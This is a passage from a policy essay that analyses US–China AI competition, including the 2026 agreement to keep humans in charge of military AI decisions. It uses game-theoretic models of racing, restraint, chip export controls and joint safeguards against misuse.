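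The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major operations on its own. Xi also made a broader appeal, urging both countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and ensure it always stays under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Neither side has explained how the military agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

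By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk, to warn each other of incidents and to keep people in charge of the most serious military decisions. None of these agreements limits how fast either country builds more capable AI, so both could comply fully and still race.

These agreements may be easy to keep because breaking them would gain little. A nuclear power that can already retaliate gets no obvious benefit from letting AI decide when to launch, and it would risk a catastrophic error. For such a state, the choice to keep a person in charge is close to a harmony game. The temptation to automate grows when decisions must be made in seconds. Arbel and Tokson note that Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Rendall and colleagues write that automated launch decisions might also appeal to weaker nuclear powers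 that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent.

### The argument that there is no race

Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of an AI race altogether, because they think a race needs a finish line and AI has none. A lead also tends to shrink because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that a few countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. They think AI is easier to copy than these technologies, which depend on factories and skills that are hard to reproduce.

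This is better understood as a claim about payoffs than as a reason to give up game theory. Two states can still choose between speed and caution when there is no finish line, but the gain from speed changes. In the earlier example of RAND's model, first place was worth 100 and second place 20, and the crossover point was a shared cost of 16. If leaks let the loser catch up quickly and raise the value of second place to 80, the crossover point falls to 4. A shared cost of 10 then makes the contest a stag hunt with a belief threshold of 40% instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

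Leaks also give the United States more reason to be cautious while it leads. If Chinese developers learn from each American advance, slowing the American frontier also slows China somewhat, so the United States gives up less of its lead than it would in a race without leaks. The effect would be weaker if China could make the next breakthrough by itself.

The main difficulty for Arbel and Tokson's argument is a system that can improve itself. They doubt it would improve fast enough to give a lasting lead, because gains in AI have so far required ever more computing power, and chips and electricity would become bottlenecks. But they also think the strategic advantages of superintelligence could be enormous. Their case against racing for it depends more on the danger of building a system nobody knows how to control than on the lack of a finish line. As in a stag hunt, that danger would make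 it less attractive to race while the other country holds back, but only for a government that believed the danger was real.

They are more convincing about the effect of the word "race". If each government treats the other's investment as proof of hostile intent and responds by investing more, the belief in a race can produce one. This is the security dilemma that Jervis described. The record is then harder to interpret, since a race that began with a mistaken belief would soon look the same as one that began with a real conflict of interests.

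Babic and Wong still use a game, but the prize in their stag hunt is avoiding dangerous mistakes and gaining from trade in AI. They choose this game partly because many people can use an AI model at once, while its owner can keep others out. Those two features are not enough to identify a stag hunt. Two companies could both benefit from sharing programs that any number of people can use, and each could still prefer to receive the other's work without giving away its own, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Identifying the game requires knowing how each side ranks the outcomes on the particular issue.

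### Factions, companies and third countries

A two-player matrix also assumes that each government ranks the outcomes in a single order. The American record on chips suggests otherwise. Bessent voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, then played them down. The Commerce Department issued the November rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Many members of Congress want tighter controls than either Trump or Biden imposed. The House has passed a bill to cover remote access, and some senators want Congress to review licences for chip sales.

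A group can have inconsistent views even when each member's views are consistent. Suppose three equally powerful factions are choosing between selling chips to China, banning the sales, and trading chips for a joint slowdown.

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Industry** | Sell | Ban | Joint slowdown |
| **Security hawks** | Ban | Joint slowdown | Sell |
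| **Safety advocates** | Joint slowdown | Sell | Ban |

Of the three factions, two prefer selling to a ban, two prefer a ban to a joint slowdown, and two prefer a joint slowdown to selling. The government could therefore cycle through these policies indefinitely without anyone changing their mind. An analyst in Beijing who took each change as a signal of American intentions would be misled. A promise of restraint would also be less reliable, because a different coalition could overturn it.

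Companies have their own interests in the race. A chipmaker gains by selling to both sides, while a developer may want its foreign competitors cut off from chips. Babic and Wong point out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, emphasises safety at home but supports export controls to keep the United States ahead. Some companies also weaken government policy. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. If enough companies evade a limit, a government that sincerely promised restraint could appear to be cheating.

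Some other countries supply what the two rivals need, so they could help to enforce a joint slowdown or help someone evade it. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Malaysia hosts data centres that Chinese companies use. Other countries might build advanced AI themselves while the United States and China waited. Babic and Wong mention the ambitions of Saudi Arabia, France, Israel and India. The two leaders are far enough ahead that this need not prevent a short pause. During a long one, each would worry more about third countries catching up, and the value of joint restraint would fall. In Matrix 2, if that value fell from 3 to below 2, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma.

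A two-player model may still be a reasonable approximation for decisions that the two governments could impose on everyone under their control, such as a cap on the size of training runs. It is a poor one for policies that depend on many companies cooperating, or that the next administration could reverse.

### Two issues, two games

Even if each government had a single set of preferences, it could face different games on different issues. One example is the risk that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon. Each country can either put strong safeguards on its models or release them without any. Suppose that a country loses 1 point by adding safeguards, that each country loses 4 points if there is an attack, and that terrorists can use whichever country's models are less protected. Both countries then need safeguards to prevent an attack. The table compares this game with the one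 over military advantage, which uses the payoffs of Matrix 1.

| | Terrorist misuse | Military advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Both show restraint (R)** | −1 | 2 |
| **Only the other shows restraint (T)** | −4 | 3 |
| **Neither shows restraint (P)** | −4 | 1 |
| **Only this state shows restraint (S)** | −5 | 0 |
| **Game** | Stag hunt, threshold 25% | Prisoner's dilemma |

On misuse, neither country gains from the other's lack of safeguards. A country that skips safeguards gets −4 whatever the other does, so it has no reason to trick the other into adopting them. Aumann's objection to promises therefore does not apply, and simple talks could be enough. On military advantage, however, each government would break a promise that the other believed.

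The belief threshold for misuse is the loss from adopting safeguards divided by the loss from an attack. If effective protection required China to stop releasing the weights of its best models, which anyone can modify to remove safeguards, China's loss from adopting safeguards might rise from 1 to 3. China would then need to be 75% confident in American safeguards before adopting its own. If that loss rose above 4, China would be in deadlock on this issue too. A disagreement about open weights could therefore make misuse a harder issue than it looks.

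Cooperation on one issue is weak evidence that the two governments would cooperate on another. An incident channel that works well would show that they can exchange warnings when both benefit. It might also build personal contacts and habits that would help in a harder negotiation, but it wouldn't show that either government would give up a military lead.

The governments could also link the two issues, so that a country which broke a military pause would lose the other's cooperation on misuse. Cheating would then bring 3 from the military contest and −4 from misuse, or −1 in total. Keeping both agreements would bring 2 and −1, or 1 in total, so neither country would want to cheat. But the punishment would also hurt the country that imposed it, and few governments would want to leave their own citizens exposed to a biological attack in order to punish a broken military pause.

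Bessent has presented the safety talks and the chip dispute as separate issues. He said the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement on human involvement in military decisions, and the November chip rule took effect on the day the two leaders met. Keeping the issues separate protects the safety talks from the chip dispute, but it also gives up a penalty that could help enforce a pause.
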